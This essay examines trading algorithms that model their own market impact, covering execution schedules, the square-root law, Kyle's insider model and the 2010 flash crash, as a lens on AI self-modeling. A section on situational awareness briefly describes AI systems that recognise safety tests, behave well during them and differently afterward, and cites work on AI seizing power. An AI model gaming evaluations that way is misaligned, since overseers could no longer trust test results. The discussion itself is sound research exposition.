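# What trading agents that must model their own market impact show about AI self-modeling

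## Market impact, and four things an agent can know about itself

Market impact is the change in price that an agent's own trading causes. Everyone who trades has some, but for most people it is too small to notice. Economists call an agent a price taker if it acts as if its trades do not change the price. This is sensible for a household selling a hundred shares of a large company, but not for pension funds, hedge funds and the programs that trade for them, because their orders are large compared with what other people are ready to buy or sell at any given moment. The prices these large traders use to decide what to do are partly the result of their own earlier trades.

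Suppose a fund has to sell five million shares of a company because its investors want their money back. The shares trade at $50, and about ten million of them change hands on a normal day. The fund sells over a week, and the price falls to $48.50. The fall could come from bad news about the company, from the fund's own selling, or from both. The fund should sell the rest quickly if bad news is coming out, but slow down and give buyers time to return if its own selling is pushing the price down. A fund that mistakes its own impact for bad news will speed up, push the price lower still, and take the new fall as proof that it was right to hurry.

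In principle the question has a definite answer. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues, 2026) defines impact as the actual price minus the price that would have held, in the same market conditions, without the trades. If the shares would have ended the week at $49.30 with the fund out of the market, then 70 cents of the fall comes from news and other people's trading, and 80 cents is impact. But nobody observes the $49.30. Leclère and colleagues reconstruct such a price from the recorded orders and an assumed statistical model of how orders arrive and respond to one another. They rerun the market without the trader's orders while holding the background randomness fixed. The record doesn't fully determine that randomness, so the method gives a range of possible prices, and the accuracy of the range depends on the assumed model. Averaging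 over thousands of sales is easier, but a fund can learn little from it about a single sale, because the ordinary random movement of the price during a large order is far bigger than the average impact (Lillo, 2021, *Order flow and price formation*).

### Why trades move prices

Many exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a running list of offers to trade. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept and stays on the list if nobody takes it at once. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. The highest offer to buy on the list is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose the list has offers to buy 2,000 shares at $50.00, 3,000 at $49.99 and 4,000 at $49.98. A market order to sell 6,000 shares uses up the first two offers and 1,000 shares of the third, which lowers the bid by two cents.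 The seller has moved the price just by using up liquidity, the offers available to trade against.

A book like that cannot fill a five-million-share order at once. Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo (2008), in *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand*, stress that even busy markets display little liquidity, which is why big investors split their orders and trade the pieces over days and sometimes months. A large intended trade carried out as many small orders is called a metaorder. Splitting reduces the impact but does not remove it, since each piece tends to get a worse price because of the pieces before it.

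Prices also move because traders draw conclusions from each other's trades. Someone who sees persistent selling may suspect that the seller knows something, and lower the price they are willing to pay. The fund in the example knows nothing special, but it can't easily prove that. Trading on modern electronic markets is mostly anonymous, and Bouchaud (2009) argues in *Price Impact* that if informed and uninformed traders execute their orders in similar ways, their trades must have the same impact on average.

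However, trades and price changes can be correlated even when the trades don't influence the price. A skilled trader who sells just before bad news will see the price fall, but it would have fallen anyway. Figures for average impact mix this kind of foresight with real influence, and researchers still dispute how much each contributes. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports no consensus on the mechanism behind even the best-known regularity in the data, the square-root law relating impact to order size.

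The price's movement after the fund stops selling is another clue to what caused the drop. The part of the price change that fades is temporary impact, and the part that stays is permanent impact. (*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) instead calls the fading part "transient" and uses "temporary" for the impact while the order is still trading.) Lillo discusses a large database of institutional trades in which about two thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the same day and about one third after some 50 days, though ordinary price noise over the longer period makes the second figure uncertain. Donier and Bonart (2014), in *A Million Metaorder Analysis of Market Impact on the Bitcoin*, looked separately at the roughly 3% of metaorders that ran in isolation from other traders' orders. Those had almost no permanent impact, whereas metaorders that coincided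 with other people's buying or selling did have one. Donier and Bonart therefore read permanent impact as a sign of what other traders went on to do, not of any knowledge about the asset's real worth. If the price climbed back over the following weeks, that would suggest the fund's own selling had caused the drop, but the fund would learn this only after it had sold.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

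So the fund needs information about itself as well as about the company. A self-model is information an agent holds about itself and uses to predict or decide. The idea is familiar from robotics. In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to predict how their own bodies would move, then to walk and jump inside those predictions. Across six robots, the method's advantage over learning directly from the same amount of data grew with the number of ways the body could move. The researchers describe the method as separating a model of the self from a model of everything else.

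A program can meet this definition without being conscious. A single number in a file, the expected cost of selling, is enough if the program's orders depend on it. So we learn little from asking only whether a trading program has a self-model. It is more useful to ask which of four things the program has information about: the effects of its actions, its past and pending actions, its decision rule, and its situation.

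**Effects.** An impact model is a rule, given or learned, that predicts how the agent's trades will move the price. For the fund, it might be an estimate that selling 1% of a day's volume, or 100,000 shares, lowers the price by a certain number of cents. A program without an impact model can draw badly wrong conclusions from market data. CFA Institute's *The New Demands of Optimal Execution* (2026) describes a model that detects price rises after aggressive buying in a thinly traded market and uses the pattern to forecast prices, even though the buying itself caused the rises. But little of what an impact model captures is specific to the agent. Lillo reports that prices respond to the net total of all the metaorders under way, because traders cannot tell them apart. A rule that predicts the fund's impact would therefore predict a stranger's about equally well, and it becomes knowledge about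 the fund only when the fund applies it to its own orders.

**Actions.** To do that, the fund has to know what those orders are. By Thursday it may have sold 3 million shares, have offers for 200,000 waiting in the book, and have 1.8 million still to go. Because impact fades slowly, Thursday's price still reflects some of Monday's selling, and a program that has lost its records cannot allow for it. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, distinguish the parent order, which is the decision to trade a given quantity, from the child orders that carry it out. Usually only the trader knows the parent order, and everyone else sees the child orders one at a time. A system can predict the effects of its actions without keeping track of them. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, built a small neural network that allowed for its own actions when predicting but kept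 almost no readable trace of having recently acted.

**Decision rule.** This is knowledge of what one would do in circumstances that have not yet come about. Imagine that the fund has a standing rule to sell everything it has left if the price drops below $48. With the price at $48.50 and 1.8 million shares to go, its own selling could well set off the rule. A fund with an excellent impact model and perfect records would still miss this if it left the rule out of its forecasts. (Researchers test language models for the same kind of knowledge, for instance by asking a model to predict its own behavior, as in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), or to say which of two equally applicable rules it would follow, a test that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses.)

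Other people also matter, since they may be able to predict the rule or may be following it themselves. Prediction is easier than one might expect because buy orders tend to follow buy orders and sell orders tend to follow sell orders, so a run of selling is a fair sign of more to come. In the London Stock Exchange data that Lillo reviews, traders splitting their own orders account for more than 75% of this persistence.

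It is less clear whether being predictable does harm. Barone and Lillo studied Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where traders can choose a type of order whose size, direction and duration are public from the start. They compared 465,000 of these announced orders with 4.3 million large orders that traders had split up without announcing them. The announced orders moved the price by about 10 basis points (0.1%) less while they were trading and left about 5 basis points less permanent impact, with little to no sign of others trading ahead of them. But traders chose whether to announce, and those acting on valuable information had good reason not to. The same trader did better when announcing, but this does not fully settle the matter, since a trader may have different motives on different days. Barone and Lillo also cite work by Battalio and colleagues on institutional orders sent to electronic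 dealers, which found that the dealers quickly detected the parent order and that the order as a whole cost more.

When many traders hold similar positions, one trader's selling hurts the others and may force them to sell too. This is called crowding, and a shared decision rule is an obvious cause. Lillo cites an estimate by Brière and colleagues that trading in the same direction as other large orders can cost up to 0.4 points of price volatility, while a trader almost alone on the other side can gain about 0.3. The fund's impact model could be perfectly accurate about the fund itself and still miss most of that cost.

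**Situation.** Here, an agent knows its situation if it knows whether it is trading in the live market or being tested on recorded prices. Firms usually run such a test before they let a program trade with real money. Recorded prices don't react to the program's trades, so it could sell all five million shares in a minute and the next price in the file would be the same as if it had sold none. Selling slowly, which saves money in the live market, therefore gains nothing in the test.

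### Situational awareness

AI safety researchers call something close to this last kind of knowledge "situational awareness". Cotra (2022) uses the term for a "cluster of skills" in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay on how ordinary training methods might produce an AI that seizes power. The skills include making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world, and understanding what forces shaped oneself and how one's actions affect the outside world. Cotra places situational awareness on a spectrum, with computer-controlled video game characters at the bottom and laboratory mice, dogs and schoolchildren further up. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) also describe a spectrum in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They add that behavioral tests can measure situational awareness, and that it should not be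 confused with awareness as philosophers or psychologists use the word.

Cotra's definition of situational awareness is too broad here because it covers the effects of one's actions. A program with a decent impact model would have a little situational awareness by definition, so the claim that market impact encourages situational awareness would be true without any evidence from trading programs.

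*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines situational awareness more narrowly. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like it, can recognize which of those stages it is currently in, and knows that all this applies to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He learns that the actor needs a daily medicine, but does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he might be the man in the story. A trading program could fail in the same way if it had the firm's entire testing manual in its database but did not connect the manual to the prices it was receiving.

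Laine and colleagues turned the concept into a benchmark in 2024. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey that draws on their work, the benchmark has seven task categories and more than 13,000 questions, and the concept involves knowing facts about oneself, drawing inferences about one's situation, and acting on both. From here on, the term means an AI system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in training, testing or real use, which is what these narrower accounts have in common. Evaluation awareness is the part that concerns recognizing tests. It worries safety researchers because a system that can recognize a safety test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

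### A strong claim and a weak one

Cotra expects training to encourage situational awareness, as do Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, because information about oneself helps to earn reward on many tasks. Trading is a convenient place to examine that reasoning, because a large trader that ignores its own market impact loses money, and the loss can be measured at least roughly.

The strong form of the claim is that optimizing under self-impact leads agents to develop all four kinds of self-knowledge in turn. Each step has a plausible financial motive. Impact is expensive, so the agent learns the effects of its trades. Those effects linger, so it keeps track of what it has done and what it still has to do. Other traders anticipate or copy it, so it comes to represent its own decision rule. And since its trades have different effects in a test and in the live market, it gains by working out which one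 it is in.

The weak form of the claim is that market impact requires only the first kind of self-knowledge, the ability to predict what the agent's own orders will do to the price. Engineers can keep the records, risk managers can consider who else follows the same rule, and the program needs no information about whether it is in a test.

If the strong form is right, agents that move prices should know more about their own rules and circumstances than equally capable price takers do. If the weak form is right, the only difference should be that the agents that move prices have an impact model.

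## Execution algorithms that price in their own trades

Suppose a program has 100,000 shares to sell in one or more slices, and each share in a slice lowers the price of the whole slice by $0.00001. Selling everything at once lowers the price by $1 and costs $100,000. If the program sells ten equal slices instead, and enough buyers return after each one for the price to recover fully, each slice sells for 10 cents less per share. This costs $1,000 per slice and $10,000 in total. Splitting saves $90,000 because the cost of a slice grows with the square of its size.

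By this arithmetic, a thousand slices would reduce the program's effect on the price even further, but selling them would take longer, and the price may fall for unrelated reasons while the program waits. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) shows how to balance price impact against this risk. Researchers still use its model as a benchmark for execution algorithms, the programs that carry out large orders.

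### The Almgren-Chriss schedule

In the model, temporary impact lowers the price of the current slice only, while permanent impact also lowers the price of every later slice. If permanent impact is proportional to the number of shares sold, it costs about the same on any schedule made of small slices. For example, if each share sold permanently lowers the price by $0.000002, the price ends the day 20 cents lower and the average share sells for about 10 cents less. The program loses about $10,000 whether it sells evenly or mostly in the morning, so permanent impact matters to the decision to sell but hardly affects the best timing.

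Temporary impact and risk do depend on timing. Say the stock typically moves by $1 a day. Selling steadily over one day costs $10,000 in temporary impact on average, but the proceeds have a standard deviation of about $58,000, because the program is holding unsold shares while the price wanders. Almgren and Chriss look for the schedule that minimizes the expected cost plus r times the variance, where r measures how much the trader dislikes risk. When temporary impact is proportional to the speed of selling, the answer is

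x(t) = X sinh(k(T − t)) / sinh(kT)

Here X is the size of the order, T is the deadline, and x(t) is the number of shares still unsold at time t. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is almost a straight line near zero and almost an exponential further out. For short slices, k² = rs²/c, where s is the volatility in dollars and c is the temporary impact per unit of selling speed. The formula follows from requiring that moving a few shares from one slice to the next no longer improves the schedule. This is true when the curvature of the path, x″(t), equals k²x(t) throughout, and only the sinh curve satisfies this while starting at X and ending at zero.

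With k close to zero the path is a straight line, and with a large k the program sells most of its shares early. In the example, a trader whose risk aversion makes kT equal to 2 gives up $1,900 in expected cost to reduce the standard deviation by about $11,000:

| Schedule | Unsold at midday | Expected temporary cost | Standard deviation of proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the first slice | 0% | $100,000 | $0 |
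| Evenly through the day | 50% | $10,000 | $58,000 |
| Almgren-Chriss with kT = 2 | 32% | $11,900 | $47,000 |

Almgren and Chriss proved that the trader can fix this schedule before the first trade. Price changes in their model are independent of one another, so the program can't use past prices to predict where the price will go next. Rerunning the calculation at noon with the remaining shares and hours gives the rest of the morning's plan. The fund in the previous section risked mistaking its own impact for bad news and selling faster. An Almgren-Chriss program can't make that mistake because it draws no conclusions from the price, but it also ignores real bad news. Almgren and Chriss recommend a new plan when an event such as an earnings announcement changes the behavior of the market.

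The order size X does not appear in k, so the program would sell a million shares over the same period as a thousand, which looks wrong. Almgren and Chriss attribute this to their assumption that impact is proportional to the amount traded, which they chose largely because it makes the problem solvable.

### The square-root law

Measured impact grows more slowly than that. According to the square-root law, a metaorder moves the price on average by

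I = Y s (Q/V)^0.5

where Q is the size of the order, V is the volume that trades in a day, s is the daily volatility, now as a percentage of the price, and Y is a coefficient often put at about 0.5. If s is 2% and the order is 1% of the day's volume, the impact is 0.5 × 2% × 0.1, or 0.1%. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

The formula does not include trading speed. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one making up 0.1% of market volume while it trades and the other 1%. Their impact is essentially the same, although the first takes ten times as long. Splitting an order is still better than placing it all at once, but on this evidence slowing it down further saves much less than the opening example suggests, since buyers evidently don't return in full between slices.

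In the most thorough test of the law, Sato and Kanazawa (2024, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*) used records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with identifiers for the trading accounts. They treated each run of buying or selling by one trader as a metaorder and estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 stocks (many companies count twice because the exchange reassigned the account identifiers in 2015). The average was 0.489. When they simulated prices with an exponent of exactly 0.5, their method also returned 0.489, so the corrected figure is 0.500. The simulation also reproduced most of the variation between stocks.

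They then repeated the exercise for 1,293 active traders and got an average exponent of 0.493. The variation between traders was about what chance would produce, so individual trading styles made no detectable difference. The coefficient Y is less settled. It averaged 0.84 across the Tokyo stocks, while *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports about 0.7 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after a correction for reconstructing the orders from anonymous data. A firm therefore has to estimate Y for itself, although it can take the exponent from the literature.

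Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, used the Tokyo records to test whether impact follows a square root because of what traders know. They shuffled the traders' identities and assembled artificial metaorders from the trades of unrelated people. These metaorders followed the same law as the real ones, even though nobody had planned them and no single piece of information lay behind them. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that impact is essentially mechanical. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026), a simulation study, also points to the mechanics of trading. The law largely broke down when the researchers stopped traders from splitting orders or stopped new offers from refilling the book, but it survived their other changes.

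Bouchaud and colleagues also give a simple argument that d should be one half. If M independent orders of equal size make up a day's volume, and each moves the price by Ys(1/M)^d, their squared impacts add up to Y²s² × M^(1−2d). If large orders account for the same share of the day's variance however many there are, this sum can't depend on M, so d must be one half. They admit that they can't yet explain why the share should stay the same.

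*Diffusive Market Impact* (Bonart, 2026) defends a different explanation, first given in *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026). Price changes in busy markets are close to unpredictable, and Bonart assumes this would be true with or without any particular trader. The trader's own contribution must then also be a series of unpredictable steps, and the typical distance such a series covers grows with the square root of the number of steps. This requires other traders to trade away whatever is predictable in the effect of each participant's orders. A trader's impact law, which Bonart calls a "moving target", would therefore depend on that trader's own habits, and someone who changed style to exploit the law would eventually face a different one.

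Bouchaud and colleagues doubt that an anonymous market can do this. Impact grows with the square root of the volume a trader has executed since the order began, so the market would have to detect when each order began. One reading of Bonart's argument also implies that an isolated order, placed long after the trader's previous one, should deviate from this square-root law. That doesn't seem to fit the data at their firm, Capital Fund Management, though they are checking again. Bonart replies that many traders, each with a little private information, can together remove the predictable part over years of trading, even if none of them can identify whose orders they are reacting to. A trader whose pattern of orders differs sharply from the market's would be a good test, but Bonart knows of no study that has found one.

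This dispute matters for self-modeling because, if Bonart is right, the correct impact model for a program depends on how that program usually trades. If impact is mechanical, the program can use the same model as everyone else.

### Impact that fades

The impact of each slice fades gradually, so some of it remains when the next slice trades. Propagator models treat the price as the sum of the impacts of all past trades, each partly faded. The propagator is the function that gives the fraction of an impact remaining after a given time. In Obizhaeva and Wang's model, impact fades exponentially, losing the same proportion in every interval of equal length.

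If half of the impact fades between one slice and the next, the discount grows with each of the ten slices. The first sells 10 cents below the original price, the second 15 cents below (10 from its own impact and 5 left over from the first), and the third 17.5 cents below. The discount approaches 20 cents, and the order costs about $18,000 instead of $10,000.

If the price impact of trades fades exponentially, a program can account for its past trades by keeping a single running total, d(t). *Adaptive Execution* (Park and Van Roy, 2012) uses the rule d(t) = r·d(t−1) + u(t), where u(t) is the latest order and r is the fraction of impact that survives each period (not the risk aversion in the earlier formula). If impact fades in a more complicated way, the program can keep several such totals with different values of r.

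Choosing the propagator is harder. Modelers usually exclude combinations of impact and fading that would let a trader profit from buying and then selling the same shares. The standard propagator also gets the effect of speed wrong. It can produce square-root impact only by predicting that an order executed ten times faster has about 3.2 times the impact, which Bouchaud and colleagues say would be impossible to miss in the data. Researchers also disagree about how much impact eventually fades. In Bonart's simplest example it declines by 50% to 60% from its peak, but Bouchaud and colleagues read the evidence as showing that it falls close to zero when the trader had no special information.

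### Kyle's insider

Almgren and Chriss take the impact coefficients as given. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) derives one from the behavior of other people in the market. The model has an insider who knows what an asset is worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and competing market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell the insider's orders from the noise traders'.

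In the version with a single round of trading, the price is $50, the insider knows the asset is worth $52, and the market makers raise the price by $0.00001 for every share of net buying. A price taker, which assumes its trades don't move the price, would expect to make $2 on every share and would buy as many as it could afford. Kyle's insider knows that buying x shares raises the price by $0.00001x, so its expected profit is x(2 − 0.00001x). This is largest at 100,000 shares. On average, the price then rises to $51, the insider makes $100,000, and half of the mispricing remains. Buying 200,000 shares would bring the average price to $52 and the expected profit to zero.

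Stopping halfway is best whenever impact is proportional to order size. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) shows that under square-root impact the trader should go further, until its own trading has used up two thirds of the expected gain. In Kyle's full model, the insider spreads the purchases over many rounds of trading, so the information enters the price gradually.

Where does the $0.00001 come from? The market makers have to decide how much an extra share of buying should raise their estimate of the asset's worth, and that depends on how strongly they think the insider reacts to information. If they believe that the insider buys b shares for every dollar of mispricing, the right coefficient is

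λ = bS² / (b²S² + N²)

where S is the standard deviation of the asset's worth and N is that of the noise traders' orders. With S = $2, N = 100,000 shares and b = 50,000, λ is exactly $0.00001. Suppose the market makers wrongly thought that b was 25,000. They would set λ at $0.000008, and the insider would respond by buying 62,500 shares per dollar. The model is in equilibrium only when the market makers' belief about the insider's rule matches what the insider does.

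The insider's impact coefficient, λ, thus depends on the insider's own decision rule, or at least on what the market makers believe that rule to be. But to choose an order, the insider needs only the value of λ, which the insider could estimate from past prices. The insider needs to consider the market makers' beliefs when planning to change strategy and predicting what λ will be afterwards.

Kyle's model predicts impact proportional to order size, which contradicts the square-root law, so it is not a good guide to the size of impact in real markets, but the point about beliefs doesn't depend on that. *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) describes a simulated exchange in which market makers learn from the orders they receive. Schedules optimized for fixed impact coefficients performed poorly there because the market makers adapted to the predictable trading and exploited it.

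### Telling a good forecast from a push

A firm usually estimates its impact from its own trading records, but those records may not show how much of a price rise its buying caused. Suppose its forecasting model correctly predicts a rise of 0.3%, the firm buys, and the buying adds another 0.1%, so the price rises by 0.4%. If the firm buys whenever its forecast is positive, and only then, the records contain no cases in which one happened without the other. An analyst who attributes the whole rise to the buying will think that impact is four times as large as it is, and the firm will trade too little. If the analyst instead attributes it all to the forecast, the signal will seem a third stronger than it is, and the firm will trade too much.

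Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, measured the first kind of error in an artificial market where they knew the true impact. Hidden information influenced both the orders and the price. When its influence on the price was strongest, ordinary regression overestimated impact by 68%. When they switched that influence off, the same regression underestimated impact by about 43%, because it inferred the effect of sustained buying from brief fluctuations in the order flow. More records of the same kind would not have fixed the overestimate, because they contain no proxy for the hidden information.

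The agent's trading can also change the forecast. In a model from Donnelly and Lorig's *Optimal Trading with Differing Trade Signals* (2020), the agent's signal weakens as the agent acts on it. The equation for the signal includes one extra term, proportional to the speed of trading, to represent this.

Park and Van Roy studied a program that has to learn its impact coefficients while it trades. The obvious method is to estimate them from the data so far, trade as if the estimates were correct, and update after each trade. But if early noise makes the program overestimate its impact, it trades less and so gets less evidence about impact, which means the overestimate is corrected only slowly.

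Park and Van Roy's alternative, CTRACE, pulls the estimates toward zero, which makes overestimates rarer and encourages the program to trade and learn. It also keeps the old estimates until enough time has passed and a measure of confidence in the new ones has crossed a threshold, so the program doesn't overreact to odd price movements. Park and Van Roy compared its risk-adjusted profit with that of a trader who knows the true coefficients from the start, and proved that the expected gap grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of time. The bound for an earlier learning algorithm grows faster, roughly with the square root of time. In simulations, CTRACE beat both that algorithm and the obvious method.

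Park and Van Roy assume that their algorithm, CTRACE, already knows how well its signals predict prices, because a trader can learn this by watching the market without trading. That is fair for a newcomer, but a large fund that has traded on the same signals for years has no recent record of what the market does without it, so it lacks the information that CTRACE starts with.

### Funds that raise their own returns

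One way around the problem is to study trades that are not driven by the trader's forecast, such as those exchange-traded funds (ETFs) make when investors put new money into them. The fund generally buys more of what it already holds, on the same day and in the same proportions. These purchases raise the prices of its holdings and therefore its reported return. *Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024) calls this part of the return self-inflated.

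One fund's price quadrupled between March and August 2021 and collapsed soon afterwards. Its positions were 20 times the daily trading volume in the stocks it held, so an inflow of 1% of its assets meant buying 20% of a day's volume. Under the square-root law, with a daily volatility of 2% and Y = 0.5, those purchases would raise prices by about 0.45% in a day. The fund took in more than 200% of its assets in new money.

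Inflows might also arrive because investors have heard good news about the stocks. To separate the two explanations, van der Beck and colleagues compared funds with similar inflows but different holdings, using daily data on 1,868 American ETFs from 2019 to 2024. Among funds that held easily traded stocks, inflows had almost no relation to that day's return. Among the 10% whose positions were largest relative to trading volume, returns rose steadily with inflows. Good news should have raised returns in both groups, so the difference suggests price impact. In a further regression, they allowed for the possibility that money flowing into larger or more concentrated funds is better informed, and the estimate barely changed.

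For funds that were both large and concentrated, self-inflated returns explained 8% of the variation in returns over time. Investors treated these returns as if they reflected skill. They put new money into funds about as readily after self-inflated returns as after other returns, and the new money pushed prices up again. About half of the initial impact disappeared within five to ten days. Van der Beck and colleagues estimate that this cycle shifts around $500 million a day between investors, broadly from those who arrive late to those who arrived early. They stress that they are not accusing the funds of fraud, and the study doesn't test whether managers know how much of their record is their own impact.

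A trading program could make the same error if its developers judged it by past profits on positions it was still buying. Those profits would seem to show that the strategy works and justify giving the program more money, but they would reverse when it tried to sell.

### What the program stores about itself

An Almgren-Chriss program can avoid the worst of this with very little information about itself: the size of its order, a schedule, and a few coefficients. It also needs a running total of its past trades if impact fades, and a measure of how reliable the coefficients are if it has to learn them.

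The schedule is a forecast of the program's own behavior. At nine in the morning, the program already has the number of shares it will sell at three. The forecast comes true because the program follows it, so the program needs no separate information about how it makes decisions. CTRACE's forecast of itself is false, because it chooses each order as if it would always use its current estimates. It is designed to replace those estimates, but its performance guarantee still holds.

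An Almgren-Chriss program has no information about its own situation. Given the same order and coefficients, it would follow the same schedule in a test on recorded prices as in the live market.

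## Two programs that misjudged their own trading in 2010 and 2012

An Almgren-Chriss program sets its whole schedule before the first trade. Many firms instead use programs that sell a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume, because a busy market can usually absorb more. One such program was running on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, during the flash crash, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

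### Selling 9% of the volume

The seller was Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company that wanted to protect the shares it held against a falling market. To do this, it set out to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and gain or lose value with the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their joint report at length. The program started at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time. Each minute it aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. The price fell almost 5% in the last three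 and a half minutes before 2:45. At 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what it had held at the start of the day, and the program had been selling more than twice that number every minute. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover.

The fall spread to individual shares. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49, and $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

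High-speed trading firms were among the first buyers of the program's contracts, but such firms avoid holding large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the program set out to sell 75,000. Once they had as many as they wanted, they sold, often to each other. In an extreme example from the joint report, the fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just before the pause and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Kyle calls this the "hot potato" effect in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of lecture slides. Each of these trades counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

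The program used trading volume to measure how much selling the market could absorb. That is reasonable on most days, but that day volume rose sharply while offers to buy disappeared, and part of the extra volume was a response to the program's own sales.

### How the loop grows

A small model gives an idea of how strong this loop can be. Let S be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, V0 the number the market would trade without it, and r the program's percentage. Suppose that each contract it sells leads other traders to trade k more. The volume for that minute is V0 + (1 + k)S, because the program's own sales count too, and in the next minute the program sells

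S(next) = r V0 + r(1 + k) S

If r(1 + k) is less than 1, sales settle down where S(next) equals S, at r V0 / (1 − r(1 + k)) contracts a minute. If it is more than 1, each round of selling leads to a larger one and sales grow without limit. For r = 0.09, the dividing line is at k = 10.1. The table uses an invented V0 of 20,000 contracts a minute:

| Extra trades per contract sold (k) | Steady sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
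|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,980 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 3,910 | 20 minutes |
| 12 | none; sales keep growing | just over 7 minutes |

With k = 5 the program sells about twice as fast as with k = 0. In both cases its sales settle at exactly 9% of total volume, so a supervisor who checked only that percentage would see nothing wrong. With k = 12 it sells 1,800 contracts in the first minute, and each later minute's sales are 1,800 plus 1.17 times the previous minute's. It sells about 3,900 in the second minute, 6,400 in the third and 21,200 in the seventh, for a total of almost 72,000 over the seven minutes.

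The real sale also took about 20 minutes, but other combinations of V0 and k would fit that just as well, and in reality k can't have stayed constant from minute to minute. The program's change of pace is better evidence that it followed the volume. It took 13 minutes to sell the first 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* summarizes the regulators' early findings, which put the end of the selling at 2:51, so the other 40,000 took about six minutes.

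The company had sold this many contracts before. According to the joint report, on that occasion it used both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

### How much of the crash was the program's fault?

Waddell & Reed argued, also in FOW, that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the company. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume, that the program made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and that it did more than half of its selling while the price was rising. CME Group also described the 9% rule as a way to adapt to liquidity.

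The 5% figure is a weaker defense than it appears. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share would drop from 9% to 4.5% even as it sold more contracts. A share of gross volume also understates how much selling the market had to absorb. The fast traders were mostly reselling contracts they had just bought, whereas the program only sold, so other traders had to end up holding everything it sold.

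The point about the rising price is harder to dismiss. If 40,000 contracts could be sold in six minutes during a recovery, a sale of that size and speed isn't enough to crash a market by itself. For a sale of 1.3% of a day's volume, with Y at 0.5 and a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law from the previous section would predict an impact of 0.5 × 2% × 0.114, or about 0.1%. Even a program with a standard impact model would not have predicted a 5% fall, so the state of the market must have mattered a great deal.

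Kirilenko and colleagues looked for a change in the behavior of the fast traders and didn't find one. The relationship between their buying and selling and the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before it. Kyle's slides draw the conclusion that their holdings were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it. They did make it worse at one point. A later study, *HFTs and Flash Events Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs*, cites the finding that they sold off 2,000 contracts just before the pause, during the most abrupt part of the fall. But if this was their normal behavior, the seller could in principle have allowed for it, which makes the design of the program look worse. (The joint report drew on an early version of this research, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

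Other crashes and simulations give some support for blaming the sale. Kyle and Obizhaeva list the 2010 crash among several that followed large sales, including the January 2008 plunge, when the bank Société Générale was quietly selling a rogue trader's positions. The list would be stronger evidence if it also covered large sales that didn't lead to a crash. In a simulation described in HackerNoon's *How Trading Algorithms Can Trigger Flash Crashes*, the crash was limited when the program's percentage of volume was small and deepened as the percentage rose, with everything else held constant.

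Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more weight on a broken link between markets. Normally, when E-mini futures become cheaper than the shares in the index, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, or a fund that holds them. This lets a seller of futures reach buyers in the stock market as well. Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence, which they call suggestive, that this arbitrage broke down during the crash, so the program could reach only the buyers in its own market, at great cost to the seller. If they are right, an estimate of the program's impact that was accurate for an ordinary day would have been far too low for those few minutes. The company would be less to blame for misjudging the impact, but still responsible for a program that kept selling at any price.

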